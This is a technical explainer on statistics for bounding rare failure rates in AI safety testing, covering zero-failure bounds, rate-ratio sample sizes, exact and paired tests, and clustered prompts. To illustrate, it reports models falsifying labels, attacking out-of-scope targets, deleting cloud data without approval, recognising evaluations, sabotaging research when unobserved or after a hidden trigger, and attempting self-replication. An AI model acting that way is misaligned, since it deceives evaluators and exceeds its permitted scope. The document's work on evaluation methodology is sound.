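With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is 1.4 failures per 100,000 trials. Below it, 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Halving is a modest reduction, since even odds would still leave a one-in-three chance of the higher rate. For a tenfold reduction, the boundary rises to 4.6 per 100,000.

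The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about cost. Reichherzer and colleagues ran several hundred thousand trials on a small model, using a program to grade the answers. A test that needs a human expert to read every answer may be limited to a few hundred. Kaur's boundary depends on the assumed limit, so it will move as trials get cheaper.

Kaur bases τ on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the system is unsafe start even, a test with no failures has to cut those odds to 1/100. The engineers would then need about 5,750 tasks without a failure, almost twice as many as the rule of three requires.

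### One failure compared with none

Kaur also finds that a record with no failures can be stronger evidence than a record with one. For example, a clean record over 520 trials is 13.7 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Kaur measures evidence in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio), and the clean record carries 1.4 times as many bits as a record with one failure.

The arithmetic is correct, but both records favor the lower rate. With 520 trials and r = 0.5, testers expect 5.2 failures if the higher rate is 1%, so a single failure favors the lower rate by 6.8 to 1. One failure favors the higher rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%. Kaur mentions this reversal in passing, but the abstract omits it.

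When one candidate rate is twice the other and the higher is between about 0.13% and 0.27%, a clean record favors the lower rate more strongly than a single failure favors the higher, though both are weak evidence. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, for example, a clean record favors the lower by 1.7 to 1, and one failure favors the higher by 1.2 to 1. When the higher rate is below 0.13%, the failure is the stronger evidence. As failures get rarer, its ratio approaches 2 to 1, while the clean record's approaches 1 to 1, which is no evidence at all. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the system is capable of failing in that way, which no clean record can rule out.

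### The older argument about very reliable systems

In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not establish the failure rates required of life-critical software, such as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year using Bayesian reasoning. Someone who knows almost nothing about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for a year without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running another year without failing. Likewise, an engineer who starts with a uniform prior and sees 2,995 clean tasks should put the probability that the next 2,995 are all clean at about 50%.

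Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet was at least as safe would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

A coding assistant is easier to test than a car or an aircraft, because testers can run thousands of copies at once and a task may take only minutes. They still need about three million trials with no failures to show a failure rate below one in a million, and each trial has to be graded accurately.

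### Adding other evidence to a clean test

These arguments concern what testing alone can show, but a tester can also use evidence from before the test. In conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, the tester states a limited prior judgment and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose code reviews and earlier experiments have made the engineers 90% sure that the leak rate is at most 0.02%. The worst case consistent with that judgment is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.02% and a 10% chance that it is just above 0.1%.

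Using the likelihood ratio, the engineers then need 934 clean tasks, about a third of the number required by the rule of three, to be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 0.1%. If they were only 50% sure beforehand, they would need 3,679.

Another option is to test a system's parts separately. A key leaks only if the assistant writes it and the filter misses it. The engineers could test the assistant without the filter, and test the filter on log lines that contain planted keys. If the two failures are independent, 47 clean tests of each part would put the upper bound on the leak rate just under 0.1%. Testing the whole system would take 2,995 clean tests to reach a bound of 0.1%.

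The assistant and the filter may not fail independently, because an unusual key format might confuse both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a bound by Bishop and Povyakalo that allows any relationship between the failures of different parts. For the same tests, it gives 3/94, or 3.2%, which is no better than the bound from 94 tests of the whole system. Component tests therefore save trials only to the extent that the engineers can show the parts fail for different reasons.

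Kaur suggests replacing fixed prompts with a test that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones. For example, an expert attack campaign might succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe increase by a factor of 9. Getting the same increase from a benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts with no failures, if unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems, its failure would increase the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

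These success rates are hypothetical. To measure them, testers would have to run the campaign against a system known to have the dangerous capability and against systems known to be acceptable. According to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports even the first rate. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the previous answers.

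### The population tested and the system in use

An upper bound applies only to the population that the testers sampled. Apollo's 20,000 runs without a failure all used prompts that explained why accurate labels mattered. In 10,000 runs without that explanation, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, falsified labels 17 times. This observed rate of 0.17% was more than ten times the upper bound from the runs with the explanation.

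The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar effect when it gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Benchmark prompts may also differ from ordinary requests. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. Finding no failures on such a benchmark does not bound the failure rate in ordinary use unless testers have reason to think the two rates are related. Kaur had no real attacks to compare with the benchmarks, so the benchmarks may still represent real attacks well.

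The bound also assumes that the system behaves during the test as it does in use. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, given that rate and a testing period of only three days. If half of the 20,000 clean runs were uninformative about real use, the upper bound calculated from the remaining 10,000 would be twice as high, at 0.03%. Even that may be too low, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

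Souly and colleagues tried to make their simulated coding sessions realistic, and on ordinary tasks the models they asked could barely tell them from real ones. The best model identified the simulation 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were easier to spot because the stakes were unusually high. A model might also sabotage research only when confident of escaping notice, or only after a trigger that the tests did not include. No number of clean runs without that trigger would bound the failure rate when the trigger is present.

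In writing about its own simulated audits, Anthropic chose most of its case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested, but it called this "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

### Failures at deployment volume

Suppose people give a system like GPT-6 Astra a million coding tasks a day, similar to those in OpenAI's simulation. The simulation produced no highest-severity flags, but the upper bound on their rate is 0.0055%, so the result is compatible with up to 55 a day. It also produced 34 flags at the next level of severity, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without approval. At the same rate, a million tasks would produce about 630. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users, so neither number is a forecast for the public product.

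### Clean runs at the milestones of an agent task

In tests for dangerous capabilities, testers count how often the system succeeds. An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps) might have to pass several milestones to set up a copy of itself on a new server. Because complete successes are rare, in 2024 Phuong and colleagues ran agents ten times at each milestone, starting each run from a prepared state before that milestone. On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all of these runs.

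Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the risk that such a record leaves open in a longer campaign. If an agent makes ten attempts at each of four milestones and never succeeds, the result is still compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with an 8.8% chance of success per attempt at every milestone. The risk over the longer campaign then depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

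If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass all four milestones in a row. The probability of doing so from a given starting attempt is 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. In a campaign of 169 attempts, a run of four could start at any of the first 166, so the probability of completing the task is at most about 166 times that, or 1.0%. A more exact calculation shows that the probability stays at or below 1% for up to 185 attempts.

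If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. Its chance of finishing is then 0.8% within ten attempts and 1.2% within eleven. The same forty clean runs therefore support a claim that the chance of finishing is at most 1% for 169 attempts if the successes must be consecutive, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

The gap widens for longer campaigns. To show at the same confidence that an agent has at most a 0.01% chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 clean runs if a failed attempt erases all progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

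These limits depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. The agent's chance of passing the next milestone in a real campaign must be no higher than it was from the prepared state in the test, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. The agent must also have no way to skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. The clean runs do not test either condition.

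The transport assumption would fail if an agent learned from its failed attempts, or if a hidden cause affected all of its attempts. Suppose that every attempt succeeds in 8.8% of campaigns, perhaps because the target has a weak password, and every attempt fails in the rest. Tests that start a fresh campaign each time would find an 8.8% success rate at each milestone. With two milestones and no loss of progress, assuming independent attempts would give a 0.8% chance of finishing in two tries, but the true chance would be 8.8%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

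## How many trials it takes to detect a ratio between two rates

To test whether long conversations triple the rate of leaked keys, the engineers can run one group of tasks in short conversations and another in long ones, then compare the number of leaks. Statisticians call each group an arm. The failure rate is p₀ in the baseline arm (short conversations) and p₁ under the condition (long conversations), and the ratio between them is R = p₁/p₀.

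### The variance of the log rate ratio

The earlier comparison of short and long conversations used the logarithm of R, which puts a doubling and a halving at equal distances from zero. Its variance follows from the relative error of a failure count, which is about 1/√μ when the expected count is μ. A small relative change in a number changes its natural logarithm by the same amount. For example, a count that is 5% too high has a logarithm that is about 0.05 too high. The logarithm of the count therefore has a variance of about 1/μ. The two arms are independent, so their variances add. With n trials in each arm:

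Var(ln R̂) ≈ 1/(n·p₁) + 1/(n·p₀)

R̂ is the ratio that the engineers observe. After the study, they replace n·p₁ and n·p₀ with the numbers of failures they counted.

At the 5% significance level, a two-sided test (one that looks for a change in either direction) finds an effect when ln R̂ is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true ln R has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of trials per arm:

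n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · (1/p₁ + 1/p₀) / (ln R)²

Here z_α/2 is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84, so the first factor is 7.85. In *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, Gu, Ng and colleagues derive a one-sided version that uses 1.645 instead of 1.96.

| Rate ratio, from a baseline of 0.1% | Trials per arm | Expected failures, baseline arm | Expected failures, other arm | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
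| 1.5 | 79,500 | 80 | 119 | 199 |
| 2 | 24,500 | 25 | 49 | 74 |
| 3 | 8,700 | 9 | 26 | 35 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| 1/2 | 49,000 | 49 | 25 | 74 |
| 1/10 | 16,300 | 16 | 2 | 18 |

The engineers therefore need about 8,700 tasks of each kind to detect a tripling. The 8,000 of each in the earlier example give 77% power. If length raises the rate by only half, they need nine times as many.

The total number of failures needed to detect a ratio R is 7.85 · (1 + R)² / (R · (ln R)²), which doesn't depend on the baseline rate. Detecting a doubling takes about 74 failures whether the baseline is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, but at 1 in a million, getting that many failures takes 24.5 million trials per arm. Solving for R instead gives the minimum detectable effect. With 10,000 tasks per arm and a baseline of 0.1%, the smallest increase detectable with 80% power is about 2.8-fold.

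Gu and colleagues apply the log ratio to a 1985 study by Stampfer and Willett of hormone use after menopause. There were 60 cases of heart disease in 51,477 person-years among women who did not take hormones, and 30 in 54,309 among women who did. The first rate is 2.1 times the second, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 3.3. The logarithm of the ratio is 3.3 standard errors from zero.

That study had enough cases to rule out chance, but later randomized trials did not find that hormones protected the heart. The women who chose to take hormones differed from the others in ways that affected their risk. Engineers who compare leaks in existing logs have the same problem, because users may bring harder tasks to long conversations. They can avoid it by randomly assigning tasks to short or long conversations.

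### Increases take fewer trials than decreases

A condition that doubles a 0.1% failure rate takes 24,500 trials per arm to detect, while a safeguard that halves the rate takes 49,000. Each study needs 74 failures across its two arms, but the safeguard makes failures rarer, so it takes more trials to collect them. In general, detecting a cut by a factor of R takes R times as many trials as detecting an increase by the same factor. According to Kaur, safety reports claim a 50% reduction more often than any other improvement. For a failure rate that starts at 0.1%, a fair test of that claim takes about 98,000 trials in total.

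The key filter is a larger improvement, if it really cut the leak rate from 0.1% to 0.02%. Comparing the old and new versions directly would take about 18,200 tasks with each, while showing only that the new version's leak rate is below 0.1% took 9,154 tasks in all.

For the tenfold changes in the table, the expected number of failures in one arm is only 1.6. The formula is unreliable at such small counts because the logarithm of a count near zero varies widely from sample to sample, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. An exact calculation shows that 1,600 trials per arm would detect a tenfold increase with about 95% power, and that about 1,100 would be enough for 80%. For a tenfold decrease, about 11,000 trials per arm would be enough for the same 80% power, instead of 16,300.

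Larger reductions take fewer trials to detect, but the formula wrongly requires more trials as the cut grows beyond ninefold. A safeguard that eliminates leaks entirely takes about 7,900 tasks per arm to detect with 80% power, fewer than any partial reduction. With 10,000 tasks per arm, the smallest cut the engineers can detect is about 13-fold, and the smallest increase is 2.8-fold.

### The exact test

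The exact calculations above use a test that Przyborowski and Wilenski published in 1940, which is based on how the total number of failures splits between the two arms. If the arms are the same size and the condition has no effect, each failure is equally likely to come from either arm. If the true rate ratio is R, each failure has a chance of R/(1 + R) of coming from the arm with the condition, or 3/4 for a tripling. For a given total, the number of failures from that arm therefore follows a binomial distribution that does not depend on the baseline rate. If the arms differ in size, the chance becomes n₁R/(n₁R + n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of trials with and without the condition.

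Suppose the engineers find no leaks in short conversations and five in long ones. If length made no difference, all five leaks would fall in the same arm with probability 2/2⁵, or 6.3%, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. With six leaks, the probability is 2/2⁶, or 3.1%. So when one arm has no leaks, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant.

| Failures in the baseline arm | Fewest failures in the other arm for two-sided significance | Observed ratio |
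|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Undefined |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 23 | 2.3 |

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, repeat an example from Przyborowski and Wilenski. A seed company finds no weed seeds in a 100-gram sample from a sack of clover seed. The buyer takes another 100 grams from the same sack and finds three. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.25 (the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two underlying rates are equal), so the buyer has little reason to complain.

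Like the Clopper-Pearson bound, the exact test is conservative, which reduces its power somewhat. In simulations by Gu and colleagues with equal arms and expected counts from 11 to 60, its false-alarm rate was 4% or less in about two-thirds of the settings, against a target of 5%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose a test that estimates the common failure rate from the data and then adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the one observed. Its p-value for the weed seeds is 0.088. Its false-alarm rate seldom exceeded the target, and then only slightly.

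Krishnamoorthy and Thomson compared the two tests on a study of aircraft parts, in which the old part was thought to fail twice as often as the new one. For 90% power, the exact test needed 3,039 flying hours and their test needed 2,829, or 7% fewer. An earlier calculation, based on a normal approximation, had given 2,925 hours, but the exact test had a power of only 88.9% with that many.

*Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) gives a two-step method for choosing the sample size for a version of the exact test. For 80% power, the planner first finds a total number of failures at which the test would detect the ratio 89% of the time, then chooses enough trials to produce more than that many failures 89% of the time. Since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8, the study is sure to reach 80% power, though it uses more trials than necessary. Peña's simulations also show that relying on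 a normal approximation is risky when counts are low, because its false-alarm rate was sometimes above the target and sometimes far below it.

Haldane's idea of fixing the number of failures also works for comparisons when the engineers don't know the baseline rate. They run short and long conversations in equal numbers until they have seen 30 leaks in total, and they conclude that long conversations leak more often if nine or fewer of the leaks came from short ones. They have a 2.1% chance of reaching that conclusion if length makes no difference, and an 80% chance if long conversations leak three times as often. If short conversations leak 0.1% of the time, the study needs about 7,500 conversations per arm when the rate triples and 15,000 when it stays the same. If the baseline is half what they expected, the study needs twice as many conversations but has the same power.

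### Bounding the ratio when one arm has no failures

If one arm has no failures, the observed ratio is zero or undefined, but the engineers can still put a bound on R. They apply the Clopper-Pearson interval to the share of failures that comes from one arm, then convert the limit on that share back into a ratio. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson trace this method to Chapman in 1952.

Suppose the old and new versions of the assistant each run 10,000 tasks. The old version leaks ten keys, and the new version, with the filter, leaks none. If each leak has probability q of coming from the new version, the chance that all ten came from the old version is (1 − q)¹⁰. This chance is 5% when q = 0.26. Because both versions ran the same number of tasks, the ratio of the new leak rate to the old is R = q/(1 − q), so the upper bound on R is 0.35. The engineers can claim, with 95% confidence, that the filter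 removed at least 65% of leaks.

For x failures in the baseline arm and none in the other, the upper bound is:

R ≤ 20^(1/x) − 1

It takes eight baseline failures to show in this way that a safeguard at least halves the rate. If instead the baseline arm has no failures, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 1/(20^(1/x) − 1), where x is now the number of failures under the condition. For example, six leaks in long conversations and none in short ones would show that length raises the rate by a factor of at least 1.5. This case has no upper bound because the baseline rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If the arms differ in size, the bounds in both cases are multiplied by n₀/n₁.

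A quicker approach divides the new version's upper bound (3/10,000) by the old version's observed rate (10/10,000). The resulting upper bound on the ratio, 0.30, is too low because it treats the old rate as exactly known. Another common approach, which Gu and colleagues use in their comparison of tests, replaces the zero with 0.5 so that the log-ratio formula works. With this change, six failures against none gives a p-value of 0.09 instead of 0.03, and nine failures against none are needed for significance.

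### Splitting trials between the arms

Equal arms are the usual choice, but they don't give the most precise estimate of a ratio. For a fixed total number of trials, the engineers want to minimize:

1/(n₀·p₀) + 1/(n₁·p₁)

Moving one trial from the long arm to the short arm reduces the first term by about 1/(n₀²·p₀) and increases the second by about 1/(n₁²·p₁). At the best split, these two changes cancel, so n₀²·p₀ = n₁²·p₁ and:

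n₀/n₁ = √(p₁/p₀) = √R

The baseline arm should therefore be √R times as large as the other. For a tripling, that means about 10,250 short conversations and 5,900 long ones. The total is 16,200, which is 7% less than the 17,300 needed with equal arms. The reduction is 3% for a doubling and 21% for a tenfold increase. If a safeguard lowers the rate, R is below 1, so the arm with the safeguard should be larger.

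*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes Neyman allocation, which minimizes the error in the difference p₁ − p₀. For rare failures, it puts √R times as many trials in the arm with the higher rate, the opposite of the rule for a ratio. Most of the error in a difference comes from the arm with more failures, because its absolute error is larger. Its relative error is smaller, so most of the error in a ratio comes from the other arm.

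Even for a difference, the best split depends on how the test estimates its error. *Revisiting Optimal Allocations for Binary Responses* (2025) considers a test that pools the failures from both arms to estimate their variance. For that test, the baseline arm should again be the larger one, by a factor of √R when failures are rare. *Is 1:1 Always Most Powerful?* (2025) argues more generally that the best split depends on both the effect measure and the test.

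With the exact test, the √R rule can require more trials than equal arms. Gu and colleagues calculated the expected number of failures needed in the lower-rate arm to detect a fourfold ratio with 90% power in a one-sided test. The exact test needed 5 with equal arms and 8 with the √R split, which puts twice as many trials in the lower-rate arm as in the other. At a baseline of 0.1%, that is 10,000 trials in total for equal arms and 12,000 for the √R split. Gu and colleagues round the failures up to whole numbers, so the size of the gap is approximate, but even 7 failures with the √R split would have meant 10,500 trials.

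Equal arms are therefore a reasonable default when failures are few and all trials cost the same. If trials under the condition cost c times as much as baseline trials, the log formula's best ratio of baseline trials to condition trials becomes √(R·c). If a task in a long conversation costs four times as much as one in a short conversation, the engineers would run 3.5 times as many short ones as long ones, or about 14,000 short and 4,000 long. This would cost about 30% less than equal arms, mostly because of the difference in price.

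### Running the same tasks under both conditions

The engineers can run every task twice, once in a short conversation and once in a long one, instead of giving each arm its own tasks. This paired design ensures that neither arm has harder tasks. It can also reduce the number of trials needed if the same tasks tend to fail under both conditions.

Each pair of runs has one of four outcomes: both leak, neither leaks, only the short one leaks, or only the long one leaks. In 1947 Quinn McNemar proposed a test that uses only the pairs in which exactly one run fails, which are called discordant pairs. If length has no effect, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. With b pairs in which only the long run leaks and c in which only the short one does, the test statistic is:

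z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The result is significant at 5% if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. An exact version of the test uses the same coin-toss calculation as before, with discordant pairs in place of failures. Six discordant pairs that all go the same way are again the fewest that can reach significance.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, show how much the choice of version can matter. In a study of 161 patients with a blood cancer, 16 entered complete remission after an extra round of treatment and 6 left it. The standard test gives a p-value of 0.033 and the exact test gives 0.053. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.035.

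A comparison of the tests covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true effect. The exact test's false alarm rate averaged only 2%. The standard test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points, and the mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. A study of rare failures may have thousands of pairs, but it will have about as many discordant pairs as these scenarios did, so the results are still relevant. The mid-p test can reach significance with five discordant pairs, all in the same direction, while the exact test needs six. Because the mid-p test doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate of 5% or less, engineers should choose between it and the exact test before they see the data.

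### How many pairs

The number of pairs depends on the discordant share, ψ, which is the probability that exactly one run in a pair fails. Let δ be the difference between the two failure rates, p₁ − p₀. In 1987 Connor published a sample-size formula for McNemar's test, which for rare failures is very close to:

N ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² · ψ/δ²

Here N is the number of pairs. The engineers usually have an idea of δ but not of ψ. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a range for ψ. The smallest possible value is δ, which occurs when every task that fails at baseline also fails under the condition. The largest value the paper considers is p₀ + p₁ − 2·p₀·p₁, which occurs when failures at baseline and failures under the condition are independent.

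For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, ψ therefore lies between 0.1% and 0.3%. The engineers need about 23,500 pairs if the failures fall on unrelated tasks, and about 7,850 if every baseline failure recurs.

| Rate ratio, from a baseline of 0.1% | Pairs if failures are unrelated | Pairs if every baseline failure recurs | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 78,400 | 15,700 | 5-fold |
| 2 | 23,500 | 7,850 | 3-fold |
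| 3 | 7,840 | 3,920 | 2-fold |

Pairing saves nothing if the failures are unrelated. The numbers in the second column are slightly below the earlier ones for separate arms only because Connor's formula uses the difference between the rates instead of the difference between their logarithms. When every baseline failure recurs, the engineers expect about eight extra failures under the condition, whatever the rate ratio, which gives an 80% chance of seeing at least six. The largest possible saving is a factor of (R + 1)/(R − 1), so pairing can save the most when the ratio is small.

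The engineers can estimate the overlap with a few reruns. They take tasks that leaked in short conversations, run each one in a long conversation, and count how many leak again. If s is the share that do, then ψ ≈ p₀ + p₁ − 2·p₀·s. With s = 0.5, detecting a doubling takes about 15,700 pairs. Ten reruns give only a rough estimate of s, so it is safer for the engineers to assume less overlap than they observe.

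The most cautious plan assumes that no task fails under both conditions. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, makes this assumption by setting the discordant share to the sum of the two tools' miss rates. Compared with assuming that failures are unrelated, this can greatly increase the sample size when errors are common, but it barely changes it when the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.2%.

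### The cap on correlation

Some planners describe the overlap with a correlation, φ, instead of the discordant share. It is 0 when failures under the two conditions are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, so it can only be 1 if the two failure rates are equal. If long conversations fail twice as often as short ones, at least half of the long conversations that fail are paired with short ones that don't.

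Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the exact limit. With p₁ larger than p₀, it is:

φ_max = √[p₀(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₀))]

For rare failures this limit is close to 1/√R, or 0.71 for a doubling, 0.58 for a tripling and 0.32 for a tenfold increase. Planners can easily exceed it if they borrow a correlation from an ordinary benchmark. Kotawala found correlations of 0.45 to 0.99 between the answers of neighboring models on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. If the engineers used 0.9 to plan a study comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the formula would give about 3,560 pairs. They would then expect only 3.6 more leaks in long conversations than in short ones. Even if every short-conversation leak recurred in the paired long conversation, they would usually have fewer than the six discordant pairs that the exact test requires.

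### A factor-of-two calculator slip

Kotawala also describes an error that halves the sample size. A planner whose calculator handles only separate arms might multiply its answer by 1 − φ to allow for pairing. This works if the answer includes the variance of both arms, but if it includes only one arm's variance, the result is about half the correct number, and a study planned for 80% power has only about 50%.

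In Kotawala's example, two models answer 65% and 60% of questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.30. The correct sample size is 1,028 questions. The shortcut multiplies 736 by 0.7, which gives 515. Kotawala attributes the 736 to the program G\*Power, the R package pwr, and a formula in Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook. Another tool, statsmodels, returns 1,471, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives 1,030, close to the correct answer.

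The arithmetic of the error is right, but the list of tools is doubtful. Comparing two separate groups with these accuracies takes about 1,470 questions each, while 736 is the number needed to compare one group with a fixed rate. The formula in pwr's function for two proportions gives 1,471, so a planner who used that function would avoid the error. Kotawala does not claim to have found the error in published evaluations.

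When failures are rare, counting only one arm's variance in a paired study can cut the calculated sample size by more than half. With rates of 0.1% and 0.2% and a correlation of 0.5, this mistake gives about 5,700 pairs instead of the 12,400 needed, and power falls to about 48%. Engineers can check for it by setting the correlation to zero, which should give about as many pairs as an unpaired study needs trials per arm. If the result is half that number, the calculator has made this mistake.

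## Trials that share a prompt, template or environment

The engineers need about 8,700 trials of each kind to detect a tripling, but they may not have that many different tasks. Suppose they have written 300 prompts, each describing a realistic coding task, and run each one ten times. That gives 3,000 trials, but runs of the same prompt tend to have similar outcomes. If a prompt leads the assistant to print its settings while debugging, several of that prompt's runs may leak a key, whereas most prompts never cause a leak.

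Trials that share a prompt, a template, a source or a test environment form a cluster. Trials run at about the same time can also be correlated. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats repeated runs as independent but warns that temporary server conditions or rate limits could make them fail together. The error margins would then be too narrow.

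### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between clusters. It is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. The chance that a prompt that failed once will fail again on a rerun is p + (1 − p)ρ, which is close to ρ when failures are rare. The engineers can therefore estimate ρ by running every prompt once and then rerunning the ones that leaked.

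Suppose each prompt has m runs, and let σ² = p(1 − p) be the variance of one trial's outcome. The variance of a prompt's failure count is the sum of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ²:

Var(failures on one prompt) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent trials would give mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect, which Leslie Kish described in 1965 for surveys that interview several people from each neighborhood. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes the average cluster size as a reasonable value for m when clusters differ in size.

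Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For k prompts with m runs each, it is:

n_eff = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 300 prompts and ten runs of each, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones if ρ = 0.1, and 545 if ρ = 0.5. As the number of runs per prompt, m, grows, each prompt approaches the equivalent of 1/ρ independent trials. With ρ = 0.5, that limit is two per prompt, or 600 for all 300 prompts, and ten runs of each already provide 545.

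These figures apply to estimates of the failure rate over the whole population of tasks. If the goal is to estimate the average failure rate on the 300 prompts alone, every extra run improves the estimate.

### A test with no failures on 300 prompts

Suppose that 300 prompts are run ten times each and none of the 3,000 runs leaks a key. If the runs are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the leak rate of 3/3,000, or 0.10%. If each prompt either always leaks a key or never does, the nine reruns of each prompt add no information, and the bound is 3/300, or 1%.

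For cases in between, a common choice is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that each prompt's failure rate comes from a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose average is p and whose two parameters add up to S = (1 − ρ)/ρ. The chance that a prompt has no failures in m runs is:

P(no failures) = Π (b + j)/(S + j), multiplied over j from 0 to m − 1

For rare failures this is about 1 − p·h, where:

h = Σ S/(S + j), summed over j from 0 to m − 1

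When a test runs each of k prompts m times and finds no failures, the m runs of each prompt count as h independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(k·h). Ten runs of a prompt count as 7.0 independent runs if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.1, and as 2.9 if ρ is 0.5.

| Correlation between runs of a prompt | Upper bound, beta-binomial model | Upper bound, effective sample size in the rule of three |
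|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (independent) | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.34% | 0.55% |
| ρ = 1 (always or never fails) | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Using the effective sample size in the rule of three gives higher bounds because the design effect measures variance, while the bound from a test with no failures depends on the chance that no prompt fails. In the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5, a prompt that fails at least once fails in 3.4 of its ten runs on average. The 3,000 runs therefore have the same chance of no failures as about 880 independent runs (3,000/3.4).

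The design effect is larger, at 5.5, because prompts with many failures contribute more to the variance. If a failure is picked at random, the design effect is the average number of failures on its prompt. That count includes the picked failure and an average of 4.5 more from the nine other runs, which each fail half the time. This average is never smaller than the average number of failures per failing prompt, so the shortcut gives a bound that is safe but higher than necessary.

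The bound also depends on the assumption of a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.5, it could be as low as 0.18% if half of all failures come from prompts that always fail and the rest are spread thinly across the other prompts. It could be as high as 0.50% if every prompt that can fail does so half the time. With ρ = 0.1, the range is narrower, from 0.11% to 0.15%.

A test with no failures also provides no estimate of ρ, so the engineers have to get one elsewhere, perhaps by rerunning the prompts that made an earlier version leak. Without a credible value, the safe choice is to count prompts instead of runs and report a bound of 1%. If they only want to bound the average rate over these 300 prompts, the 0.10% bound is valid whatever the correlation.

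The earlier bounds for published results assumed independent trials. For example, the bound on GPT-6 Astra's rate of false labels was 0.015% after 20,000 runs without a failure. If those runs had shared 20 scenarios, and each scenario either always or never led to false labels, the bound for new scenarios would be 14%. Kaur's boundary for what a benchmark can show also assumes independence. It was 1.4 failures per 100,000 with 100,000 independent trials, but it rises to 4.7 per 100,000 with ten runs of each of 10,000 prompts and ρ = 0.5.

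### Clustered standard errors

When a test does find failures, the results contain some information about how much they cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators of language models use clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The tester subtracts the overall average from each trial's outcome, adds up these differences within each cluster, and squares the totals:

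SE = (1/n) · √[ Σ (total difference in cluster c)² ], summed over clusters

The clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one when trials in a cluster are unrelated, because their differences partly cancel, but a cluster whose trials all agree counts as a single observation.

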